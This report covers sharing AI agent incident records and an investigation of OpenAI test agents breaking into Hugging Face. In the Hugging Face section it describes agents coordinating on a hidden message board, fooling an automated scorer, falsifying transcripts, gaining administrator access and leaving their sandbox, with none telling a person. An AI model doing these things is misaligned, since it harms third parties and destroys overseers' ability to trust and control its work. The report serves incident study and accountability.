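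| What reached Epoch? | Transcripts could show what the agents sent and what came back | In three hours: 36,411 requests to the test interface, 487 messages to staff and over 200 attempts to open evaluation logs |
| What did the agents obtain? | Transcripts could show what the agents claimed to have found | Server records could show what Epoch's systems actually released |

Each running copy of an agent needs its own identity because a total like Epoch's doesn't show how many requests each copy sent. If 40 agents shared the requests equally, each sent about 910, but a single agent could have sent most of them. Unless something in the traffic distinguished the agents, Epoch would need Trajectory's transcripts to find out.

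The figures also depend partly on what Epoch did. Its staff received 487 messages partly because they had opened a channel for them, and the test interface could receive requests only once it existed. A joint record should therefore include the target's and the tester's actions in the same sequence as the agents'. When Trajectory moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the switch and reconnected to the real one. In Epoch's logs, a pause followed by new traffic could look like a second attack.

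The two accounts together explain the event much better than either does alone, but both depend on Trajectory for information about what the task was and which model the agents ran on. Trajectory has an interest in how readers judge its experiment, and only it can say first-hand what it told the agents. The model is easier to check because Google makes Gemini and might have its own records of the calls. If those calls carried an identifier that also appeared in the requests to Epoch, someone outside Trajectory could match the calls to the requests.

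## How can agent records be shared without exposing people, companies or weaknesses?

Anyone matching Google's records of the Gemini calls to the requests that reached Epoch would need both sets of logs, which contain much more than the incident. In the accountants' case, sharing the logs could harm several parties. The mail administrator may not want the partners to learn who reported the bounced message. The client whose tax return the assistant attached had no part in the report, but the transcript may contain the whole return. The accountants and the assistant's maker could both lose customers. Other firms that use the assistant need a warning, but publishing the planted text before the maker has fixed the fault would help attackers.

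Protecting one of these interests can damage another. For example, if a scheme hides the name of the company that made an AI assistant, the company's other customers cannot tell whether the warning applies to them.

### Secrets in transcripts

Agents copy sensitive text from place to place. *Soei* (2026), which proposes a way to record agents' software work, examined 45 sessions from one developer and found strings resembling passwords or access keys in 16 of them. Of the 1,326 affected records, 44 were prompts that people wrote, and the rest were the agents' own messages and the commands they sent to tools. The 208 most certain matches were copies of five keys.

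*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) found credentials in 0.46% of about 231,000 sessions, but counted only credentials that people had pasted into their prompts.

Software that searches for secrets finds only the patterns it is set up to detect. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a recorder for agents, says its scanner can miss passwords and personal data. In an earlier paper, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), the developers withdrew a perfect redaction score because the test scenarios used to calculate it contained no secrets. In the one scenario with a planted secret, the secret got past the redaction in all ten runs, and the developers blamed a badly designed test.

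Transcripts can also reveal a company's working methods. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) studied agents with private instructions for specialised tasks such as DNA analysis. Other agents that learned from the raw transcripts gained 45 to 67% of the benefit of having the instructions. Rewriting the transcripts to hide formulas, thresholds and similar details removed this benefit but kept the results and the order of events for auditors. After an incident, however, a company that rewrites its own transcript could also remove evidence against itself, so someone else should be able to check the original.

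### Twelve reports from five developers

Removing names protects pilots fairly well because many crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes. Far fewer companies develop the most advanced agents, and the Frontier Model Forum tested its information-sharing arrangement among only six of them. So a reader who knows roughly what an agent did, and when, may need only a news story to identify the company behind it.

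Details that don't identify anyone on their own can identify someone when combined. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate that postcode, gender and date of birth together uniquely identify about 87% of Americans. Similarly, the month and the type of model can reveal which developer reported an AI incident. Suppose a scheme receives 12 reports from five developers, A to E, and publishes everything in this table except the last column.

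| Month | Type of agent | Reports | Sent by (not published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Programming | 1 | A |
| May | Programming | 3 | A, B, C |
| June | Web browsing | 2 | B, D |
| July | Programming | 2 | D, D |
| July | Web browsing | 1 | C |
| August | Web browsing | 2 | A, B |
| August | Voice | 1 | E |

Three of the reports are each the only one in their group. If E is the only one of the five with a voice agent, anyone can tell that E sent the last report.

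A set of records is k-anonymous if every combination of potentially identifying details that appears in it is shared by at least k records. Here k is 1, the size of the smallest group. Replacing months with quarters would leave k at 1, because the voice report would still be alone in its group. If the scheme also left out the type of agent, there would be six reports for April to June and six for July and August, so k would be 6.

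That figure overstates the protection. Both of the July programming reports came from D, so a reader who links that group to D has identified the sender of both. Counting the developers in each group is safer, but with only five developers the count can never exceed five, however many reports arrive. Developers will also read the published data. If B knows that only B and D had browsing agents in June, it can rule out its own report and identify D's.

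Quoting from a transcript can reveal even more, because AI models write in recognisable ways. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell which of eight models had written a text, and it was right 81% of the time. It was still right 56% of the time after they paraphrased the whole text and removed formatting and punctuation, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which formatting alone, such as headings and lists, identified the right chat system out of five 73% of the time.

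An agent's actions can also reveal which model it uses. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified the model behind a programming agent in 91 to 99% of tests, choosing from 24 models. They gave the agents tasks designed to bring out differences between models, so accuracy would probably be lower for an ordinary transcript. All these classifiers choose from a known list of models, but such a list is easy to draw up because the industry is small.

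### What redaction leaves behind

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews in which scientists seemed to discuss published work and had an AI agent search the web for that work. Li linked six interviews to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

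Nobody outside Anthropic could check how many identifications Li's method had missed. Wen and Li therefore created 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, whose identities they knew. They tested defences on 143 of these, and at least one AI system had already identified the person behind each one. The table gives the average success rate of 12 AI set-ups.

| Change to the transcript | Characters changed | Interviewees identified |
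|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Mask names and similar details | 0.42% | 62% |
| Mask them, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 46% |
| Remove passages that a specially trained model considers identifying | 2.64% | 35% |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34% |

Even after masking, at least one set-up identified the interviewee in 85% of the transcripts. False details protected interviewees slightly more than any other change to the text, but they would ruin an incident report. Some of the AI systems treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

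Everyone in the study had put information about themselves online, so these rates would probably be lower for most people. But a well-publicised incident at a large AI company may be just as easy to look up.

Blurring more details would make identification harder, but an investigator may need those details to find the cause.

| Detail removed | Question that becomes unanswerable |
|---|---|
| Month and type of agent | Did browsing agents start to fail in June, perhaps after an update to a tool they share? |
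| Exact times and message identifiers | Did the supplier ask for the laptop order again before the second order or after it? |
| Model version | Did an update fix the fault? |
| Planted text | Did the same attacker reach two firms? |
| Customers' names | Did the agent open the wrong customer's file? |

It is sometimes possible to answer a question about a record without revealing its details. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where the Evidence Lives*, using artificial workflows that processed customers' records. They introduced 210 faults and gave each transcript to a program that could propose a repair. When the program had the full transcripts, its repairs led to the correct result in every case. After ordinary redaction, which replaced email addresses and other recognisable patterns, they did so in only 140. The redaction also missed identifiers in other forms, so a matching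 program could still single out the customer in 225 of 240 runs (the 210 with faults and 30 without).

Two other methods preserved all 210 correct results and prevented the matching program from identifying any customer. One replaced the names with a statement such as "none of these records belongs to the requested customer". The other replaced each name with a code that stayed the same throughout the transcript. When Xu, Wang and colleagues tried a second, independently written repair program on 42 faults, it succeeded in 39 cases with the statements and in all 42 with the codes. Codes also let an investigator make comparisons that nobody thought of when preparing the transcript.

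Neither method hid everything. Someone who knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer from the record counts alone in 97 of the 240 runs. Removing seven counts from the version with statements stopped this without affecting the first program's repairs. The codes also covered only the kinds of identifier the researchers had planned for, and real transcripts are messier.

The accountants could do the same in their report on the $8,400 payment, replacing the partner's name with a code and stating that the approval in the mail agent's message matched no approval on record. An analyst would learn what went wrong without learning who the partner was.

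Anyone sharing an agent transcript should redact a copy after the event, not the text that the agents read while they work. *SlotGuard* (2026) warns that agents can mistake placeholders for missing values or copy them into commands, so redacting that text could cause an incident.

### Adding noise to the counts

A scheme can publish statistics instead of individual reports, but small counts can also identify someone. If the count of voice agent incidents rises from zero to one, anyone who knows that only E has a voice agent can tell that the incident involved E.

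Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the presence of a single report by adding random noise to each count before publishing it. A smaller value of the privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), means more noise and more privacy. At ε = 1, adding or removing one report changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. For a simple count, its standard deviation is:

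√2 / ε = 1.4 when ε = 1

The noise makes no practical difference to a count of 3,000, but for a count of 3 it is typically almost half as large as the count and has a 37% chance of moving the result by more than 1 in either direction. If the true count rose from 3 to 5 the following year, the noise in the two figures could easily hide the change or make it look twice as large.

The figure of 1.4 also applies only to hiding one report. If each developer could send up to ten, hiding whether a developer had sent any at all would require ten times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 14. Publishing more tables also increases the noise in each. If the same reports appear in four tables, by month, type of agent, cause and severity, the scheme has to divide its ε of 1 among them, which raises the standard deviation of the noise in each count to about 5.7.

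Noisy counts therefore suit common events, such as agents sending messages to the wrong person. A written warning is better for rare ones, because other companies can act on it without knowing whether the event has happened twice or four times.

### Linking reports without naming the senders

Matching reports before removing the names, as ASRS does, is harder when the reports go to different bodies. Suppose the accountants and an outside payroll company suffer attacks from the same internet address and report them to separate schemes. Each scheme needs to know whether the other has a report about that address, but neither wants to hand over its whole list of addresses, because some may identify the companies that sent the reports.

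The schemes could compare fingerprints of the addresses, made with a hash function like the one that protects a log from tampering. The same address would give both schemes the same fingerprint. But the older, still common kind of internet address has only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. A computer that calculates 10 million fingerprints a second can try them all in about seven minutes and find the match. A plain hash therefore hides an address only from people who don't try to recover it.

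A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so someone without the key can't identify an address by trying every possible one. A trusted body could hold the key, turn both schemes' addresses into codes and tell the schemes which codes match. It should not share the key, because either scheme could then try every address. The trusted body still sees the addresses when it calculates the codes, and a thief who obtained the key could reverse all the codes. Changing the key every year would limit the damage, but the schemes could then no longer match this year's reports to last year's codes.

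Public reports should also leave out the codes. In tests by Xu, Wang and colleagues, codes that stayed the same across transcripts let an attacker perfectly distinguish pairs of transcripts that shared a customer and input from pairs that did not.

With private matching, also called private set intersection, no third party has to see the addresses. In one version, each scheme scrambles the fingerprints on its list using a secret number and sends them to the other scheme, which scrambles them again with its own. If H(x) is the fingerprint of address x, and a and b are the secret numbers, then:

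(H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ

The order of scrambling makes no difference, so an address on both lists ends up with the same value. The schemes do the scrambling in a number system where recovering the fingerprint from the scrambled value is impractical. Each party can find out which addresses are on both lists and learns little about the rest except how many there are.

Private matching depends on both sides using honest lists. A scheme could add thousands of guesses to its list to learn which ones the other scheme has reports about, so the two would need to agree on a limit and let someone check it. Matching is also awkward for large groups, because 120 companies comparing lists directly would form 7,140 pairs. Two or three schemes could manage it easily.

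All three methods need exact matches, so the supplier's three-second clock error would prevent matching the laptop reports by time. The identifiers on the agents' messages would work much better. If they are long and random, even a plain hash hides them from outsiders, because nobody can try all the possibilities. But the other party to the message has the same identifier in its own log, so it could recognise the hash and work out who had reported.

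An analyst also has to check that two matching reports describe the same event, because many customers of a cloud provider may use the same internet address.

### Sealed evidence, vetted analysts and public lessons

A scheme could keep three versions of each transcript, with different levels of access, because no single version can serve an investigator and the public equally well.

| Version | Contents | Who may see it | In the case of the $8,400 payment |
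|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed evidence | Complete transcripts and system records | Investigators of a specific serious incident | Both agents' transcripts, including clients' data |
| Analysts' copy | Codes in place of names; exact times and model versions kept | Vetted analysts bound by confidentiality rules | The planted text, the false approval and the order of the messages |
| Public lesson | The type of failure, how to prevent it and noisy counts of common events | Everyone | Payment agents should check approvals at their source |

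This arrangement builds on Ezell and colleagues' proposed division between redacted and complete logs. They also suggest letting investigators who need to examine the model itself do so on the company's premises or through a specially built connection. Reporters' names need protection too. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* proposes a US government hub where people could reveal their identity to the staff alone.

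A promise of confidentiality does not by itself stop a court from ordering the body that holds the evidence to hand it over. ASRS limits this risk by destroying the original reports, but an AI scheme that destroyed its transcripts could not re-examine them if a similar incident happened later. Robusto argues that creating the hub by law would allow strict guarantees of confidentiality. For those guarantees to hold against a court order, the law would have to restrict subpoenas explicitly.

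A central store of transcripts could also be stolen, exposing access keys, customers' data and descriptions of weaknesses that nobody has fixed. The custodian could instead leave the sealed evidence with each company and keep only a digital fingerprint of it, but the company could still delete the evidence.

Alternatively, the custodian could store an encrypted copy of the records and split the key among itself, the company and an independent trustee, so that any two of them could decrypt the records. A thief who broke into the custodian's systems would get only the encrypted copy and one share of the key, and the company could not block an investigation by refusing to cooperate. But a court could still order two of the three to decrypt the records.

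Everyone else would have to rely on the custodian's judgement. Ezell and colleagues warn that the few people with access to confidential evidence, such as regulators, may lack the expertise to analyse it, and that private findings may never lead to public accountability. They suggest releasing part of the data or reporting regularly on trends to an oversight body. A second group of vetted analysts could re-examine a random sample of closed cases, including some where the custodian decided there was no lesson to publish.

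The custodian might also lose its funding or be taken over by an organisation that reporters do not trust. Its agreement with reporters should therefore state who would then receive the evidence and the keys, and what the custodian would have to destroy before handing them over.

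## What could investigators reconstruct after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its AI models could carry out cyberattacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a public version, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to capture a "flag", a piece of hidden data that proves the attack worked. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without unrestricted internet access.

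Many agents found ways to exchange messages, and some reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran commands on 41 of the programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face and OpenAI have each published an account of the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, wrote a third account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

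### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming an attacker. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, and staff traced this to ExploitGym. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company.

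OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI found out its agents were responsible. The credentials alone did not prove it, because two attackers could have stolen the same ones. But Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at the third company, and the three matches made a coincidence very unlikely. If the companies had exchanged only de-identified summaries, they would probably have removed all three details.

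### Three accounts of one attack

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's fuller timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs that the attacker had left on an outside code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

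| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Logs from the outside sandbox and its own security alerts | Records of its own systems, agents' transcripts and training records | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | 20 April to 20 July, with later repairs | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Main count | About 17,600 actions | 41 programs at Hugging Face that ran the agents' commands | About 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files |
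| Reason given for the attack | To steal the test's solutions | To find the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test |

Only some of the 17,600 actions took place inside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 3,779 actions for 9 July and 1,135 for 10 July. According to OpenAI, the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's live systems early on 11 July, so more than a quarter of the actions came before that. Actions peaked on 11 July, at 7,677, and so did traffic on the message board. The two reconstructions used different records, so this agreement supports both.

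Hugging Face's timeline describes the attacker as "the agent", but METR, which had the transcripts, found that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face, like Epoch, could not easily tell how many agents it was dealing with.

The accounts also differ on details. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while METR mentions two, and neither report explains the difference. OpenAI dates the first entry on the message board to 16:01 on 8 July, whereas METR puts the first message at about 23:00. METR found that the agent that started the board spent about seven hours making test entries before it wrote to anyone, which probably explains the difference in times.

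The accounts are also not fully independent. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the METR and Redwood assessment would inform its own report. METR relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the break-in. Where the reports agree on those details, the information may come from a single source.

### Six days at OpenAI

The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned only the first visit. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

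OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the nature of the test contribute?

OpenAI requested the last question. The other six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. The researchers interviewed nine OpenAI staff in some depth and could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

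The researchers had about 80 transcripts at first and later about 285, all of which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI later traced six, and a larger check suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

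For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. It used a simpler selection rule, taking every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the main message board. The researchers repeated their check and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to a probable author. METR concluded that agents in the collection wrote well over 95% of the messages. However, because one of the 100 sampled messages could not be traced, the true share could be as low as about 95%.

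This check resembles comparing hospital incident reports with patients' notes and has a similar weakness. Agents that communicated only elsewhere would be missing from both the transcripts and the board. METR found some messages elsewhere, but its searches suggested that they were a small minority.

### One OpenAI model reads another's transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read in six days. The researchers therefore gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, picked out examples and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers checked what they could.

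They caught several mistakes by the AI analysts. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

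GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved ran on it, and the rest ran on the research model. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident it would have caught them. Having models from a different family check the analysis, as in the US guidance of October 2026, would have been a sensible precaution.

The figure of about 700 attackers comes from this kind of AI classification, so it is less certain than the number of messages, which the researchers could count more directly.

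### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

Some ExploitGym tasks seem impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the weaknesses they were supposed to use. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so hundreds of them worked together to fool it. METR understands that no such check existed and that an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

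When some of OpenAI's agents found a way into Hugging Face, most of the others joined in. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that more than 90% took part.

Hugging Face concluded that the attacker wanted the test's solutions. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in late July, as did OpenAI's August report. METR reached a different conclusion after having AI analysts examine the reasoning text of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, each of which could have several reasons.

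| Reason for joining, according to the AI analysts | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or computing resources that agents could share | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack in their own task | 25 |
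| To help other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two reasons (97 + 89 − 100). The AI analysts judged that learning about the scorer was the main reason for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30. METR had no time to check these judgements carefully and found the two reasons hard to separate. For example, an agent might want another agent's transcript to learn how the scorer worked.

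The order of events supports METR's explanation. The agents could already calculate their flags more than a day before they got into Hugging Face, so they no longer needed to steal them, but they still needed a way to make them look legitimate. The private test data they downloaded doesn't show which aim they had, because it might have helped with either.

Reasoning text alone is weak evidence of motive, but here the agents wrote openly about cheating, and a search for falsified reasoning found none. The agents also often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway and gave as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

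A few agents held back. One decided the attack was malicious and did not take part. Another suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a third objected that this would be manipulative. Between three and six agents considered telling a person what was happening, but none did.

Investigators could test the motive more directly by rerunning the agents in a sealed copy of the test and telling half of them that the scorer checked only the flag. If those agents submitted their calculated flags and left the copy of Hugging Face alone, while the others attacked it, METR's explanation would be much stronger. The outside researchers could not run this experiment without the research model.

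### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain false records of what the agents did. Some agents had learned to make a transcript show an invented result, or to show one command while the computer ran another. All the examples METR found were small tests of the technique. The agents' reasoning suggests they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators.

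METR's first search for deception missed these cases. On the third visit, the researchers followed up some examples of deception and ran a new search specifically for tampering. The tests were then easy to recognise. In one transcript, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". In its reasoning, the agent then described the test as a success. Agents also announced their progress on the message board.

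The true number is probably higher than 96, because the search missed at least one case that the researchers already knew about. A more careful falsification might have left no clues, but METR thinks it unlikely that one occurred, because it would have expected to find some attempts between crude tests and a perfect forgery.

Even a tamper-evident log would have preserved these false entries, so investigators need to compare the transcript with records the agent did not write or control.

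| Record | What it can help to check | Its limits in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's server records | Which requests arrived and what data left | They cannot show what task the agents had |
| Records at other companies whose services the agents used | Where the agents stored files and ran commands | The agents had taken control of at least one outside sandbox |
| OpenAI's network and login records | When an agent connected to another system | The outside researchers could not search them directly |
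| The message board | What an agent told others at the time | Agents gained administrator access to the system that stored it |
| The files on the computer where a command ran | Whether the command had its expected effect | They may disappear when the test ends |

The last kind of check exposed one of the false entries. An agent tested the technique with a command that should have created a file, then found that the file did not exist.

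The message board was useful because investigators could compare claims from the hundreds of agents that wrote to it. But by 13 July some agents had administrator access to the system that held the board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no successful attempts. It thinks significant changes to the board are unlikely, though it can't rule them out.

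Older messages may also survive. METR writes that OpenAI replaced this system on 6 July and attested that the change erased all messages on the earlier board. OpenAI says in its report that it preserved the old system's storage. Both statements could be true if the messages disappeared only from the working system, and investigators might then still be able to recover them. METR saw only one transcript from before the change.

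The two reports are harder to reconcile on the falsified transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had given it. Perhaps the graders and monitors use a separate log, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Comparing METR's transcripts with the graders' and monitors' logs for the same 96 agents would show whether they differ.

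### What was observed, inferred and left unknown

The table separates what the investigators found in records from what they inferred.

| Question | Observed | Inferred | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | About 1,200 agents used the main board | About 700 joined the attack, according to AI classification | How many agents communicated only elsewhere |
| What did they want? | They could calculate their flags before the break-in | Most wanted to learn about the scorer | Whether they would have attacked if they had known how it worked |
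| Did they hide their actions? | At least 96 transcripts contain false entries | They were trying to fool the scorer, not people | Whether a more careful falsification escaped notice |
| Why did the attack fade? | Many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, including the main coordinators | Something outside the agents shut them down | What it was |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | Cheating increased during training | Rewards for cheating reinforced it | Which tasks or rewards were responsible |
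| How general is the behaviour? | Agents also left each other messages during training in May | Impossible tasks and long running times made it more likely | How often it would happen in other settings |

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed old training records and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the research model. In one run, agents also became more likely to probe the computer systems around them. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. Some agents had received a reward after cheating, which would have encouraged more of it.

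This is a plausible explanation, but an increase during training does not show what caused it. OpenAI could train a similar model without the faulty tasks and see whether the behaviour still appeared, but its report does not describe such an experiment. How the behaviour arose was outside the scope of METR's inquiry, and OpenAI removed some background on the model's training from METR's report to protect its intellectual property.

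OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required several unusual conditions at once. In its preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. This suggests that the agents' behavior depended heavily on the test conditions.

But the behaviour extended beyond one test and one model. OpenAI's report describes agents exchanging unauthorised messages in May, during training on unrelated tasks. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. A similar attack may be unlikely when customers use the models but still be a serious risk inside OpenAI's research environment.

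### Who chose the questions?

OpenAI chose the dates METR would cover, had to approve METR's questions and could remove any non-public information from METR's report. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asfor a review of only the events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the formal starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it saw were from 7 July or later.

These dates left out most of the warnings that OpenAI had received. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, OpenAI's own account shows that it missed some warning signs and failed to act on others:

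- **Around 26 May:** an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** staff found that someone had gained administrator access to the system that held the board.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after making repairs.

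The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. To prevent another attack, investigators would need to know why the people on call thought the test could continue, what they knew about the messages and who had authority to stop the test. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the warnings, but it is reviewing its own response to them. METR's agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs.

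OpenAI's power to redact the report seems to have done less harm than the limits on the investigation's scope. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR marks. The researchers' private report included more than 100 passages of raw reasoning text. OpenAI let them publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the others.

METR acknowledges that it considered whether its report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but any investigator who depends on companies to invite them to future inquiries will face the same conflict.

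Without the third visit, the researchers would have had about 30% of the relevant activity and would not have found that agents had successfully falsified transcripts. They could return because OpenAI chose to let them.

A voluntary inquiry does have advantages. The researchers started work eight days after OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the attack, and published their report four weeks later. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts and collected more at their request. A public body might have taken much longer to begin, and a company that expected a compulsory investigation might have shared less.

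Even so, the gaps in this inquiry make a good case for an accident-investigation body like aviation's National Transportation Safety Board. METR itself has called for independent root-cause investigations. An investigation board could choose its own dates and question the staff who let the test continue. With the power to demand records, it could compare evidence from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the other companies whose systems the agents used. It could also decide what was too sensitive to publish. The board that Senator Markey has proposed would be a start if Congress gave it those powers, enough technical staff and the money to run its own AI analysis.

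An invited team could still begin work first, while records are fresh, and hand its evidence to the public body later. Some of the most important evidence in this case may still be available, because OpenAI reports that it moved the research model into restricted storage. An investigator with the legal power to demand access might be able to rerun the model.

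## Can a failure be traced to one agent among many?

One of OpenAI's agents started the message board, another found Hugging Face credentials, about 700 joined the attack, and OpenAI's staff had let the test continue. Removing any one of these factors might have prevented the attack or changed very little. The duplicate laptop order is small enough to analyze in detail. An investigator could ask any of four questions about it, and each needs different evidence.

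| Question | In the laptop case | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The buying agent ordered twice, the sales agent shipped twenty laptops and the payment agent paid for them | Logs and agents' identities |
| Which action made a difference? | Possibly the sales agent's request to send the order again | Reruns with that action changed |
| Who could have prevented the loss? | Perhaps any of the three companies, by checking for repeats | What each company knew and controlled |
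| Who is liable? | It depends on the contracts and the law | All of the above, plus a legal judgement |

AI researchers use "failure attribution" to mean identifying the agent and the step that made a task fail, which is more ambitious than tracing an action to its source.

### Can software find the faulty step?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for testing whether AI models can trace a failure to one agent. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks are questions that require web research. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and the other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents with separate jobs such as browsing the web and reading files.

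Three experts read the logs and named the agent responsible for each failure and its "decisive error", a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contained several, they chose the earliest. They did not test their judgements by correcting the mistake and running the system again. This took about 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15 to 30% of their answers.

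Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, search each log for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2%. On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

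Newer models do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 5 on the same logs. It also tested the model with a method closer to how a human engineer works, in which the model first maps what each part of the run passed to later parts, then works backwards from the failure and checks the map against the log. None of the models in the table was given the correct answer to the task.

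| Systems | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled by algorithm | GPT-4o reads the whole log | 51% | 14% |
| Assembled by algorithm | Opus 5 reads the whole log | 67% | 46% |
| Assembled by algorithm | Opus 5 draws and follows a map | 71% | 55% |
| Magentic-One | GPT-4o reads the whole log | 53% | 4% |
| Magentic-One | Opus 5 reads the whole log | 50% | 22% |
| Magentic-One | Opus 5 draws and follows a map | 64% | 29% |

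Most of the improvement in finding the step came from the newer model, and the map added less. The dataset has been public since 2025, so Opus 5's training data may also have included some of the answers. The model still identified the wrong step in seven out of ten Magentic-One failures. The logs of those failures are longer than the others and probably closer to what an incident investigator would face.

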